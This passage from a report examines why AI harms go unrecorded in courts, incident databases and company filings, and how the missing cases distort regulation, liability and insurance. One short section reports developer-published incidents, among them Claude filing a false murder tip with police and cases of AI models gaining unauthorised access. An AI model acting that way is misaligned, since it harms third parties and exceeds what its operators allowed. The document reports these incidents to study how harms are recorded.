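Texas and Florida have gone furthest in limiting secrecy where public safety is at stake. Texas presumes that court records are open, and its rule extends to some unfiled settlements and discovery documents about dangers to public health or safety, though the parties can keep the settlement amount secret. Florida bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a *public hazard*, which includes a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again, and it voids agreements that conceal one. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI may test whether a chatbot counts as a public hazard.

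Congress has considered a federal version, the Sunshine in Litigation Act, for several decades without passing it, according to The Disinformation Chronicle's *We must reform the law to force corporate documents into the public*. Some agencies have asked for a narrower exception. In 2016 the US road safety regulator advised judges to let lawyers send it safety evidence despite a protective order. It said documents released from an Arizona lawsuit had helped it open an investigation into Goodyear tyres. The US has no equivalent safety regulator for chatbots.

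New laws would do little if judges ignored them. Most states already require a judge to weigh the public interest before sealing a record, and Reuters found that judges face no penalty for skipping this step.

### Losing the facts and losing the ruling

When a claim ends in private, the public can lose the facts of the harm, a legal ruling that would have guided later cases, or both. The OxyContin case led to a ruling, but the facts behind it stayed hidden. In Garcia's case, much of the family's evidence was public from the start, but the settlement prevented a final ruling.

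| How the claim ends | Facts the public can learn | Ruling for later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Support desk | Usually none | None |
| Arbitration | At most, basic data from the arbitration provider | None that binds a court |
| Settlement of a lawsuit | The complaint, its exhibits and other unsealed filings | Only rulings made before the settlement |
| Court decision with sealed evidence | The allegations and the outcome | Yes, though the judge may black out part of the reasoning |

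Claims that end in private can leave both the facts and the law unknown, and these two losses call for different remedies. A regulator could recover the facts by requiring companies to report serious complaints, without naming the people involved. But lawyers still wouldn't know whether courts will accept a legal theory until someone fights a case to the end. Publishing arbitration decisions would reveal more of the facts but do little to settle the law, because courts don't have to follow them.

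California requires arbitration providers to publish some data on their consumer and employment cases, such as the company's name and the result, although Estlund notes that many providers don't comply. These data could show how many arbitrations were brought against an AI company, but not what its chatbot had told the user.

Unless a court seals it, a complaint becomes public when the plaintiff files it and stays public after a settlement. Garcia's filings describe how a chatbot urged her son to "come home" to it moments before he died. Many of these cases enter incident databases through news reports of such complaints. But a complaint gives only one side's account, drawn from what the family could find on its own. Internal emails and test results usually become public much later, when lawyers argue over whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Garcia's case ended after 15 months,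 before a trial could bring the companies' records into open court.

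## What reaches AI incident databases

AI incident databases take most of their entries from the news, which covered Garcia's complaint against Character.AI when she filed it. Policymakers and researchers turn to these databases partly because few AI cases reach a court. But some of the obstacles that keep a harm out of court also keep it out of the databases, so a harm that never reaches court is less likely to appear in a database.

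### How the two main databases work

The AI Incident Database collects reports of events involving an AI system that allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. The researcher Sean McGregor started work on it in 2018, using aviation's shared accident records as the model, and a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. The database depends on people to submit reports, usually news articles, and anyone can do so. An editor then decides whether each report describes a new incident, belongs under an existing one or falls outside the database.

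The AI Incident Database's editors have no fixed test for what counts as AI, because computer scientists have never agreed on one. They follow a list of rules that grows as new cases come in, as *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains.

The other main database, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, relies on software. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, opened it to the public in 2023. A commercial news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

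| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to include | Human editors | Language models |
| Where reports come from | Submissions, mostly news articles | A commercial news service |
| Total in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Latest figure | Incident numbers up to 1880 (early December 2026) | About 19,051 incidents and hazards (mid-November 2026) |

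In spring 2026 the monitor listed more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but much of the difference comes from how the two count. The monitor's software looks for related articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that stays in the news for months can produce several entries.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a search of the monitor's 2025 American entries for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search returned 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AI Incident Database had only 12 matches for the same year, but six were individual cases. The two searches weren't identical, since the researchers had to filter the monitor's entries through its website.

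The monitor's labels can also be applied too loosely. In November 2026 it listed a robotics start-up as a hazard after the company failed to pay its staff because its chief executive had borrowed $4.6 million of company money to buy a home. The stated rationale was that a badly run maker of military robots might cause harm later. The monitor also labelled a Microsoft outage an AI incident, while noting that the company denied AI had caused it.

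Human editors can have trouble deciding what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal as an example. Editors could record it as one incident or as one for each family, and they can't say exactly when it began or ended. The same difficulty arises whenever one system fails many people in the same way, as a translation tool or chatbot might. An entry may therefore stand for one victim or for thousands.

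### Six filters

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes an incident's route into a database as a funnel with six filters, some of which resemble steps in the dispute pyramid.

| Filter | What has to happen | Closest step in the dispute pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is one that somebody can notice | Naming |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | Blaming, in part |
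| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and the record survives | None, though a lawyer needs the same evidence |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | Claiming, in part |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | None |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | None |

A person who sues has to blame somebody for the harm, but a harm enters an AI incident database only if somebody attributes it to the software. A man whom police arrest because of a false face-recognition match can sue the city without ever hearing about the match. Court records will then describe an ordinary wrongful arrest, and the databases will contain nothing about it. Conversely, a couple who lose their savings to a caller with a cloned voice may well realise that the voice was fake but have nobody to sue.

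Disclosure and claiming reach different audiences. A customer who gets a refund from a company's support desk has made a successful claim, but no journalist or database editor knows about it. Someone who posts a chatbot's offensive answer online may never complain to the company, but the post can lead to a database entry.

A database's scope filter, like a cause of action in law, determines which harms count, but it is much broader. For example, the AI Incident Database includes an AI-generated sitcom that the streaming site Twitch suspended over transphobic and homophobic jokes, even though few viewers could have sued anyone over them.

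Small differences at each filter compound into large differences in coverage. Suppose a sudden, public harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, and a slow, private one has a 40% chance. If the filters work independently, about 53% of the sudden harms and 0.4% of the slow ones enter the database. Sudden harms would then be about 130 times as likely to appear, although they are only 2.25 times as likely to pass any single filter.

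### Which harms get through

The same framework sorts incidents by how likely they are to pass all the filters. The most likely are sudden and dramatic, clearly involve AI, and happen to people who speak English and have the means to draw attention to the harm. For example, a chatbot in the United States writes something shocking, the exchange spreads on social media, and the company has to issue a statement. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is also likely to pass, because a regulator will investigate it.

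Incidents have a moderate chance of reaching a database when somebody detects and records them but they get little publicity. For example, a lawsuit or an academic survey may reveal a biased algorithm without attracting much press coverage. Governments may also keep terrorism-related incidents quiet.

Slow, diffuse harms to people with little money or influence are the least likely to appear in AI incident databases. The framework's example is a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language. It lowers the scores of people from certain postcodes, but none of them can afford to pursue the matter and no journalist covers it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody describes the pattern.

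Researchers who work with these databases drew up the three groups from experience, without measuring the probabilities. Still, a biased algorithm appears in both the moderate and the low group, and the main difference between the two examples is whether anyone sued. Similarly, without Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, few people outside the industry would have heard his complaint about screening software.

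### Lawsuits become news, and news becomes entries

Some database entries result directly from the actions of courts and regulators. In November 2026 the OECD monitor logged a Warsaw court's ruling against a company that had used an AI imitation of a voice actor in its advertisements. The next day it logged an €805 million Italian fine on Meta, whose Facebook app had gone through users' private photos without proper consent. In both cases the harm came first, and the entry appeared only when an official body acted. The monitor's matches in the search on chatbots and self-harm included lawsuits over self-harm as well as reports of the self-harm itself.

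A victim may first learn of the harm from a court. One of the newest entries in the AI Incident Database concerns a woman in Melilla, Spain. A fraudster had used her identity to open accounts at five banks, in one case with an AI-generated identity card, and she found out when three courts summoned her as a suspect.

Legal action is also easier to report than most other consequences of a failure. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract responses to AI failures from one news article for each of 9,705 entries in three databases. They found reported responses for 6,902 entries. They point out that lawsuits, regulators' orders and settlements are more often public, while engineering fixes and changes to monitoring usually stay in internal documents. A journalist can read a legal complaint on the day someone files it, but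 has no such document for a harm reported only to a support desk.

A harm that never leads to a lawsuit loses one of its main routes into the news, and so into the databases. This makes it risky to use court files and the databases to check each other. In an invented example, AI systems harm 1,000 people, and 10 of them sue. Journalists cover half of the lawsuits, and 1% of the other 990 cases reach the press in some other way. If the databases record everything in the press, they hold about 15 of the 1,000 harms, or 1.5%. A researcher who compared them with court files would find half of the lawsuits in the databases and might conclude that they catch half of all harms. Such a comparison will overstate coverage whenever lawsuits attract more press attention than other harms do.

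The examples show that the connection exists but not how strong it is, and the two records differ. Many entries describe harms that would be very hard to take to court. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the two main databases with AIAAIC, the repository of AI controversies that Xiao and colleagues studied, and counted 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. Of these, 3,828 involved deliberate misuse, such as scams and deepfakes, and in 1,706 of those the records named no organisation that had provided or deployed the system.

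AI incident databases add the most information beyond court records when AI was obviously involved but the culprit is unknown. They add the least about refused loans and rejected job applications, because people often need a lawsuit to find out that software was involved.

### What studies of the entries show

A harm that enters a database may still be hard to find. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) looked for harms to workers in both main databases in August 2024. The OECD monitor has a label for incidents that affect workers, and a search by that label returned 600 American incidents from the previous 19 months. The AI Incident Database had no such label, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents, searched the articles for words such as "hiring" and "scheduling", read the results and found 57.

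The two totals are not comparable. The monitor marked 35% of its worker incidents as future threats, which Ledford excluded from the other set, but removing them still leaves about 390. The monitor's worker label also covers people who build AI systems. Its entries followed the news and were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes drew heavy coverage. Neither total shows whether warehouse workers or actors suffer more harm from AI.

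Incident counts for children call for similar caution. Of the 1,331 incidents that Jiao and colleagues collected, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The most common specific harm to an individual child was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a ranking of the harms. Parents and police can report a fake nude image circulating at a school as a single event, while dependence on a chatbot builds up in private.

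The databases are also a poor guide to what happens after an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Since 2023 the database's editors had been tagging reports of public responses by developers or operators. Only 48 incidents had a tagged response, and 97% of the 163 tagged reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators, and others recorded companies' replies to journalists.

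Richards and colleagues found that responses were less common when it was clear which company was responsible. The same organisation had built and operated the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. In about 9% of incidents, most of them involving deepfakes, neither the developer nor the operator was known. These incidents made up 29% of those with a response, because public outcry counted as a response. For instance, after students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of girls there, the editors tagged as responses 21 reports of what parents, the school, police and politicians did.

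Institutions that changed something were often under legal pressure. Detroit's new rules on face recognition, which followed Robert Williams's lawsuit, are among the few responses from a public body. Seven of the incidents with a response involved a company whose own product had harmed its users. In four of these, the company mostly did little more than acknowledge the problem or switch off a feature. In the other three, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trade or data-protection law. These cases are few and all come from the press, so they are weak evidence about companies in general.

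### Company filings have a similar gap

Allmendinger and colleagues also compared incidents with companies' own risk reports. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, describing the risks that a reasonable investor would care about. The researchers found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident, and checked whether those reports mentioned that type of risk.

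For half of the incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular report. Companies' filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its reports of risks like Gemini's answer but had never mentioned risks like the news sites' loss of traffic.

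Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies report a harm when someone can make them pay for it through a complaint, a lawsuit or a fine. Disinformation rarely gives any one person a claim. This explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers could see only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. Alphabet might have left out a risk that mattered to investors.

The true share is probably higher than half, because even a general warning about a type of risk counted as a mention. But companies have been disclosing more. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in their filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies still warn about possible incidents much more often than they admit to actual ones. In their filings, they reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

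The comparison excluded three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents because they involved no company that files reports with the SEC. OpenAI did not file these reports, although the databases linked it to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

### The limits of editors' time

The number of incidents in a human-edited database depends on how many hours people spend on it. By spring 2026 the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous people. Most contributors say they submit articles they happen to come across, though some run keyword searches. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people, most of them current or former editors, had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters had sent only one.

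One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues about searching for more articles on an incident until new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it got. Personal interests can also shape the collection. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and Richards and colleagues note that a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports on police technology.

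The database's intake has nevertheless grown quickly. *AI Incident Roundup*, a regular review on the database's blog, numbered the new incidents from August to October 2025 as 1153 to 1253 (Atherton, 2025). Later editions covered the next three months (Atherton, 2026) and May to July (Atherton, 2026). Subtracting incident numbers gives the figures for the periods in between and since.

| Period | Incident numbers added | New numbers | Average per month |
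|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
| August to early December 2026 | 1619–1880 | 262 | About 62 |

This does not show that harm rose 80% within about a year, because editors assign a number when they add an incident, which can be long after it happened. In early December 2026, for example, they added a collision between two uncrewed boats during a US Navy test. Reuters had reported it at least three months earlier. A few weeks of extra work on a backlog would raise the monthly figure even if AI systems had caused no more harm than before.

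The OECD monitor's software can handle any number of articles, so its growth is a rough check on whether editors' effort alone explains the growth of the AI Incident Database. The monitor's total grew by about 31% between spring and mid-November 2026, and the database's grew by about 29% by early December, if incident numbers are a fair guide to its size. Editors' effort alone is unlikely to have produced such similar growth in two collections with such different methods, so both were probably following an increase in news about AI failures. But the OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. More coverage of AI in general could produce more entries without any change in how often the systems cause harm.

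### Incidents that companies publish themselves

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of incidents they had found in their own records. Unlike database entries, these accounts don't depend on a victim noticing anything. Philadelphia police had filed Claude's false murder tip as spam, so nobody would have complained about it, and no journalist could have reported it before Anthropic did. A developer can also attribute an incident much more easily, because it knows that its own model took the action.

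A company can also report how much it searched, which a newspaper usually can't. Anthropic's first transcript search for unauthorised access found one case per 47,000 transcripts. This rate is a minimum because the search missed a case. The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database have no such rates, since a news story about a chatbot doesn't include the number of conversations that went well.

But companies decide where to look, what to publish and when. Both developers concentrated on tests and internal use. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, so a database editor can't identify the victims or ask them for their account. Outsiders also can't tell which incidents the companies judged too minor to mention.

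Companies have not contributed to the shared record that the AI Incident Database was meant to start. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes this to legal risk. A detailed written account of how a product hurt someone is what a plaintiff's lawyer hopes to find in discovery, so company lawyers have reasons to prefer silence. Many companies therefore collect complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws without describing them as harms. McGregor expects product liability suits to make companies more reluctant, and cites the March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction.

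This complicates the case for clearer liability law. A ruling for plaintiffs may bring more complaints into court, where the public can read them, but it may also lead companies to record less about harms that nobody has sued over. McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could well make products safer, but outsiders might learn little about the incidents. Workday has already withheld bias tests from applicants on the ground that its lawyers had organised them.

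Company reports could help show which incidents courts and databases miss. But once a company publishes an incident, journalists write about it and the databases can pick up the articles. Researchers who compared the two later would then find the incident in both and overestimate how complete the databases had been. They can avoid this by comparing each report with what the databases held the day before the company published it.

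## How missing cases distort the signals safety policy uses

Regulators, courts and insurers use counts of AI incidents and lawsuits to judge how dangerous AI systems are, usually without knowing how complete the counts are. How much the missing cases matter depends on what they want to learn. A dozen well-documented cases can teach a regulator a lot about how chatbots harm people. But to tell whether chatbots are getting safer, the regulator also needs to know what share of all cases those dozen are.

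### What a count contains

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that a count of incidents combines three quantities. *Exposure* is the number of uses, people or decisions in which a harm could have occurred. The *harm rate* is the number of harms per unit of exposure, and the *recording rate* is the share of harms that end up in the record. So

R = E × h × r

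where R is the number of recorded incidents, E is exposure, h is the harm rate and r is the recording rate.

Suppose a database lists 100 cases of harm from an AI system in one year and 300 in the next. In the first year, people used the system 10 million times, it caused 5,000 harms, and 2% of them were recorded. In the second year, use doubled to 20 million, harms doubled to 10,000, and 3% were recorded. Recorded cases tripled, although the system still caused 5 harms per 10,000 uses.

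The number of recorded cases can stay flat while harms rise. If a database lists 100 cases in each of two years, but the share of harms it records falls from 2% to 0.5%, harms have risen from 5,000 to 20,000. If use of the system doubled over the same period, harms per use also doubled.

For most AI harms nobody knows r. Comparing two periods can get around this, because

R₂/R₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (h₂/h₁) × (r₂/r₁)

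and the last factor equals 1 whenever the recording rate stays the same, whether it is 2% or 40%. The framework relies on this when it compares one year with the next. In the first example, however, the last factor is 1.5, and an analyst who took it to be 1 would conclude that harm per use had risen by half.

Court rulings, reporting laws and press coverage can all change the share of harms that get recorded. New biometric privacy suits in Illinois came about 2.5 times as fast after the *Rosenbach* ruling, but employers' violations surely did not increase that much in the same week. A famous case can have a similar effect by prompting journalists to ask about chatbots and families to look at a relative's messages.

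The reporting rules in California's law on advanced AI, and in New York's from 2027, apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system. Neither state requires the reports to be public. Public databases may therefore hardly change, while the agencies' own counts start at zero and rise as companies learn to report.

### Ranking risks

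The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission add uses of AI to the list of high-risk systems, which face stricter rules. The Commission must consider, among other things, how widely people use the system and whether it has already caused harm. The Act mentions reports and documented allegations to national authorities as evidence of past harm. These two factors are roughly E and R, and dividing R by E gives h × r, not h. The result favours action on harms that people report. An invented comparison shows how far it can mislead:

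| | Companion app | Tenant-screening model |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 1 million | 1 million |
| Harms | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Recording rate | 20% | 0.5% |
| Recorded cases | 200 | 50 |

The screening model does ten times as much harm and has a quarter as many recorded cases.

The Act's other factors partly correct for this, because the Commission must also consider whether people can avoid the system's decisions and how much power the operator has over them. People who depend on a landlord or a benefits office are probably also less likely to complain, so considering their dependence helps account for harms missing from the record, though it is unknown whether this is enough.

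*A pragmatic classification framework* proposes ranking harms by trends in exposure and harm rate. A harm is "escalating" if the harm rate is rising and exposure is not falling, and it needs urgent attention. It is "mitigating" if exposure is rising but the harm rate is not, and it needs close monitoring. A "concentrating" harm reaches fewer people but affects them more often. A harm is "receding" if neither exposure nor the harm rate is rising. The labels don't account for the size of a harm, a limitation stated in the paper, so a large concentrating harm may deserve more attention than a small escalating one.

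### Judging whether a safeguard works

The framework treats a "mitigating" trend as a sign that existing safeguards are working, but a falling recording rate can produce the same trend. Suppose harms per use rise by 20%, while the share of harms recorded falls by 40% because the company starts settling complaints in private. Recorded cases per use then change by a factor of 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, so harm per use appears to fall by 28% when it is escalating.

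A safeguard that works can also look like a failure. If a company adds a reporting button along with better filters, harms might fall from 10,000 to 5,000 while the share it records rises from 1% to 3%, so the number of recorded harms would rise from 100 to 150.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers of the most capable models to monitoring them after release. According to the framework, the code does not specify how developers should analyse the data they collect. Two developers could draw opposite conclusions from similar complaint logs and both comply.

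Annual totals can also hide a harm that rises and then falls within the year. For example, comparing 2024 with 2025 would not separate the weeks when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering from the rest of 2025.

A company can avoid most of these problems by drawing random samples of conversations before and after a change and scoring them the same way. This measures the harm rate without relying on complaints. Outsiders usually don't have access to the conversations, so they depend on the company to do this and publish the results.

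### Rules that wait for evidence of harm

Some governments prefer to regulate AI only once there is evidence of harm. In a July 2022 policy paper, the UK government proposed to focus on issues with clear evidence of real risk, and to ask regulators to put high risks ahead of hypothetical ones. There are good reasons for this, since rules cost money and can keep useful products off the market, and a rule written before anything has gone wrong may address the wrong problem.

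A harm that is rarely recorded is hard to tell from a hypothetical one. Suppose a regulator acts once it has 50 recorded cases. By then, 500 cases will have occurred if 10% are recorded, and 10,000 if 0.5% are. At a given recording rate, a harm that spreads faster reaches the threshold sooner, but after the same number of cases.

Lawyers also turn cases away where the law is unsettled, and the resulting shortage of cases can look like a reason to leave it unsettled. Legislatures can break this cycle by acting before cases accumulate, as Illinois did on biometric data.

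A regulator could instead search for more cases after finding only a few. After five complaints about a screening model, for example, it could demand the vendor's records and compare the rejection rates of different groups. This takes far fewer resources than making a new rule, and the regulator can stop if the complaints turn out to be isolated.

Requiring companies to report harms can also reduce them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. If AI companies responded the same way, recorded incidents might rise in the first year of a reporting law even as the harm rate fell.

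### Liability as a deterrent

Liability is supposed to make companies careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. A company that pays for all of it has a reason to keep spending on safety until another dollar prevents only one dollar of harm. If it pays for only 2%, about the share of negligently injured patients who made a claim in the hospital studies, preventing $50 of harm saves it only $1. Liability then gives it no reason to keep spending once another dollar prevents less than $50 of harm, though reputation, regulation and conscience may.

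*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) gives the example of a firm with a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm could change its operations to reduce the damage from a leak to $5 million. The change reduces expected harm by 1% × $1 million = $10,000, so the firm should make it if it costs less than that. But if the firm expects to pay for only one leak in four, the change saves it just $2,500. Multiplying damages by four brings the saving back to $10,000.

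Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) argues that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award damages beyond compensation if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The general rule is to multiply damages by 1/s, where s is the probability that the injurer is held liable. The paper notes that this conflicts with American law, which emphasises how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. Under the paper's rule, a hidden bias in hiring software could justify a larger multiplier than a widely reported chatbot death, although a jury would probably be angrier about the death.

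One difficulty with the multiplier is that larger damages attract more plaintiffs. Hylton and Miceli (2005), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, point out that if one victim in ten sues and a tenfold multiplier persuades the rest to sue, the injurer pays ten times the harm. Allowing for this, they estimate that the best multiplier for deterrence is about 2 for American torts overall and 1.5 for car accidents. They find no case for multiplying malpractice damages, which is surprising given how few injured patients claim. This may be because, in their model, victims don't sue because of the cost, while many patients probably never suspected negligence.

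The distinction matters for AI harms because a damages multiplier can lead people who know about their injury to sue, but not people who don't know. Suppose a system does $10,000 of harm to each of 1,000 people, 100 of them find out, and 50 of those sue and win. The company pays for 5% of the harm, so the simple rule gives a multiplier of 20. If the resulting $200,000 awards lead all 100 who know to sue and win, the company pays $20 million, twice the harm it did. A multiplier of 10 would be right if it also led all 100 to sue and win.

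Craswell mainly objects that a multiplier is often unnecessary, because careful firms are less likely to lose in court. In the leak example, suppose the chance of having to pay is 25% without the change and 10% with it. Expected liability falls from 1% × 25% × $6 million = $15,000 to 1% × 10% × $5 million = $5,000, so the firm saves the full $10,000 without a multiplier. This argument is weaker for harms that victims can't see. Whether a rejected applicant sues depends mostly on whether she learns about the software, and a vendor's extra care may do little to change that.

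Courts would also struggle to apply the 1/s rule. A judge who sees one plaintiff cannot observe how many other injured people did not sue, and Craswell notes that few if any legal systems calculate a multiplier case by case. American antitrust law, for example, triples damages for all successful plaintiffs.

The US Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages. In 2003 it said that few awards above nine times compensation would be constitutional. That allows a total multiplier of about 10, which is enough only if s is at least 10%. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, it limited punitive damages in maritime cases to no more than the compensation awarded. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* criticises that limit as lacking a sound scientific basis.

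Polinsky and Shavell add that punitive damages against a company often fail to punish the employees responsible, because shareholders and customers bear the cost. This weakens the case for punitive damages as punishment more than as deterrence, since shareholders who lose money have a reason to demand safer products.

Large sums seem to change what companies do. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved its $650 million settlement in Illinois. For harms that give no individual a claim, such as disinformation, they suggest that public authorities could impose fines. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. Authorities can fine a company without any victim suing, but they still have to find out about the harm.

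### Insurance

Liability insurance could reward safer AI with lower premiums only to the extent that safety reduces claims, because insurers set premiums by the claims they expect to pay. Suppose a vendor's software does $1 million of harm a year and people successfully claim for 2% of it. The insurer expects to pay $20,000. A safeguard that halves the harm prevents $500,000 but saves the insurer only $10,000, which is the most it could sensibly take off the premium. If the safeguard costs $50,000, the premium saving is too small to give the vendor a financial reason to buy it.

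Unsettled law creates a different risk for the insurer. If a court ruling multiplied claims by 2.5, as *Rosenbach* may have done in Illinois, the expected payment would rise to $50,000. An insurer that had charged $25,000 would lose money on all such policies at once.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how insurers could price cover for AI agents. The proposed method starts with the cost of an incident, its probability per unit of use and the amount of use, then adjusts for the type of system, the sector, and the chance that one fault hits many customers at once. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in the market growing.

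To see whether incidents were becoming rarer per use, the company combined four series into an index, each with its own biases:

| Series | Likely bias |
|---|---|
| Generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database | Press interest raises the count, but growing underreporting probably lowers it more |
| OpenAI's reports on content it removed or others flagged | Better detection finds more violations, and the totals include duplicates and harms that OpenAI prevented |
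| Anthropic's account bans and reports on child safety | Better detection again, with much of the 2023 data missing |
| Lawsuits over generative AI | Mostly American, and they follow the legal market as well as the harm |

Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose about 3.8-fold and a matching index of AI use rose about 19-fold, so recorded incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. That rate is the number of harms per unit of use (h) multiplied by the share of harms that are recorded (r). Harms per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% if the recorded share stayed constant, by about 60% if it halved, and not at all if it fell to a fifth.

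Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each series and without each pair of series, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. No single source is responsible for the result, but the test cannot detect a decline in recording that affects several sources at once. The series that depend on outsiders do show the largest falls. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while businesses' spending on AI models grew 25-fold. OpenAI's own content actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, almost as fast as messages to ChatGPT, which grew 5.8-fold. OpenAI's figures are a reason to doubt that AI became five times safer, but they don't prove that it has stopped getting safer, because better detection may explain some of the growth. Trout and colleagues call their conclusion directional rather than definitive.

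Insurers have reacted to the uncertainty by withdrawing cover. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, filed wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability cover starting in January 2026. This cover pays when a business injures someone. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. Regulators had approved more than 80% of such filings when Trout and colleagues wrote. A few specialist insurers sell separate AI policies, with limits of up to $50 million.

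Insurance exclusions for AI harms could make businesses more careful, since they would bear the losses themselves. Exclusions could also reduce lawsuits, because a lawyer on a contingency fee has little reason to sue a small company with neither insurance nor money. Each excluded loss also leaves insurers with one less claim to learn from.

Pooled claims can be useful even when most injuries never lead to a claim. Starting in the 1980s, American anaesthetists and their insurers collected closed malpractice claims to work out how patients were harmed. Trout and colleagues report that deaths from anaesthesia became about ten times rarer over the next two decades or so, and that many people credit the project with much of the improvement. The claims covered only a small share of injuries, so anaesthetists could not use them to tell how common each mistake was, but they could learn how it happened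 and how to prevent it.

### When the record exaggerates the harm

Missing cases are only one source of error, and some others make AI look more dangerous than it is. Dramatic cases are recorded far more often than dull ones, so a regulator who reads the news may overestimate a rare harm. The scale of harm is also hard to judge from the deaths in the chatbot lawsuits. If 50 million Americans use a chatbot and it has no effect on suicide, about 7,000 of them will still die by suicide each year at the national rate of about 14 per 100,000. Some of them will have discussed suicide with the chatbot. Each such death is a reason to read the conversation, but a count of these deaths cannot show how many the chatbot caused.

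Some lawsuits also allege harms that the defendant did not cause. Most malpractice claims in the hospital studies matched no negligent injury. Nobody has measured the equivalent share for AI suits, and many of those suits will settle without a court ruling. AI may also prevent harm by replacing something worse. A crash involving driver-assistance software counts as an AI incident, but the crashes the software prevented appear in no database.

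Few recorded harms may mean that there are few harms. If a record contains no cases, a standard statistical rule of thumb implies that the true number of harms is unlikely to be above 3/r, where r is the share of harms that get recorded. If r is 2%, that limit is 150 harms, or 1.5 per 100,000 uses for a system with 10 million uses. Even a poor record can therefore rule out a high harm rate if the system is used enough and r is not close to zero.

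Researchers can often tell the possible explanations for a rising count apart if they look at more than the total:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People use the system more | Cases rise in step with use, and random samples show a constant harm rate |
| The system has become more harmful | Fatal crashes and other harms that nearly always reach a record rise faster than use |
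| People record more of the harm | Minor cases rise faster than fatal ones, and many new entries concern old injuries |
| People blame AI wrongly | Logs and investigations don't support the allegations, or non-users suffer the harm just as often |

Injury dates are probably the easiest evidence to collect on whether a rise in lawsuits reflects new harm. If lawsuits double in the year after a court ruling and most of the new ones concern injuries from before it, the ruling has probably led people to sue over earlier harm. A regulator that looked only at filing dates could mistake these lawsuits for a rise in injuries.

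When few cases are reported, a direct test is more useful. Researchers can send a hiring system pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent age or sex. If the system treats thousands of pairs equally, the absence of lawsuits over that kind of bias is reassuring. If it doesn't, the regulator has evidence of harm even if no applicant has complained.

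## Estimating and recovering the missing cases

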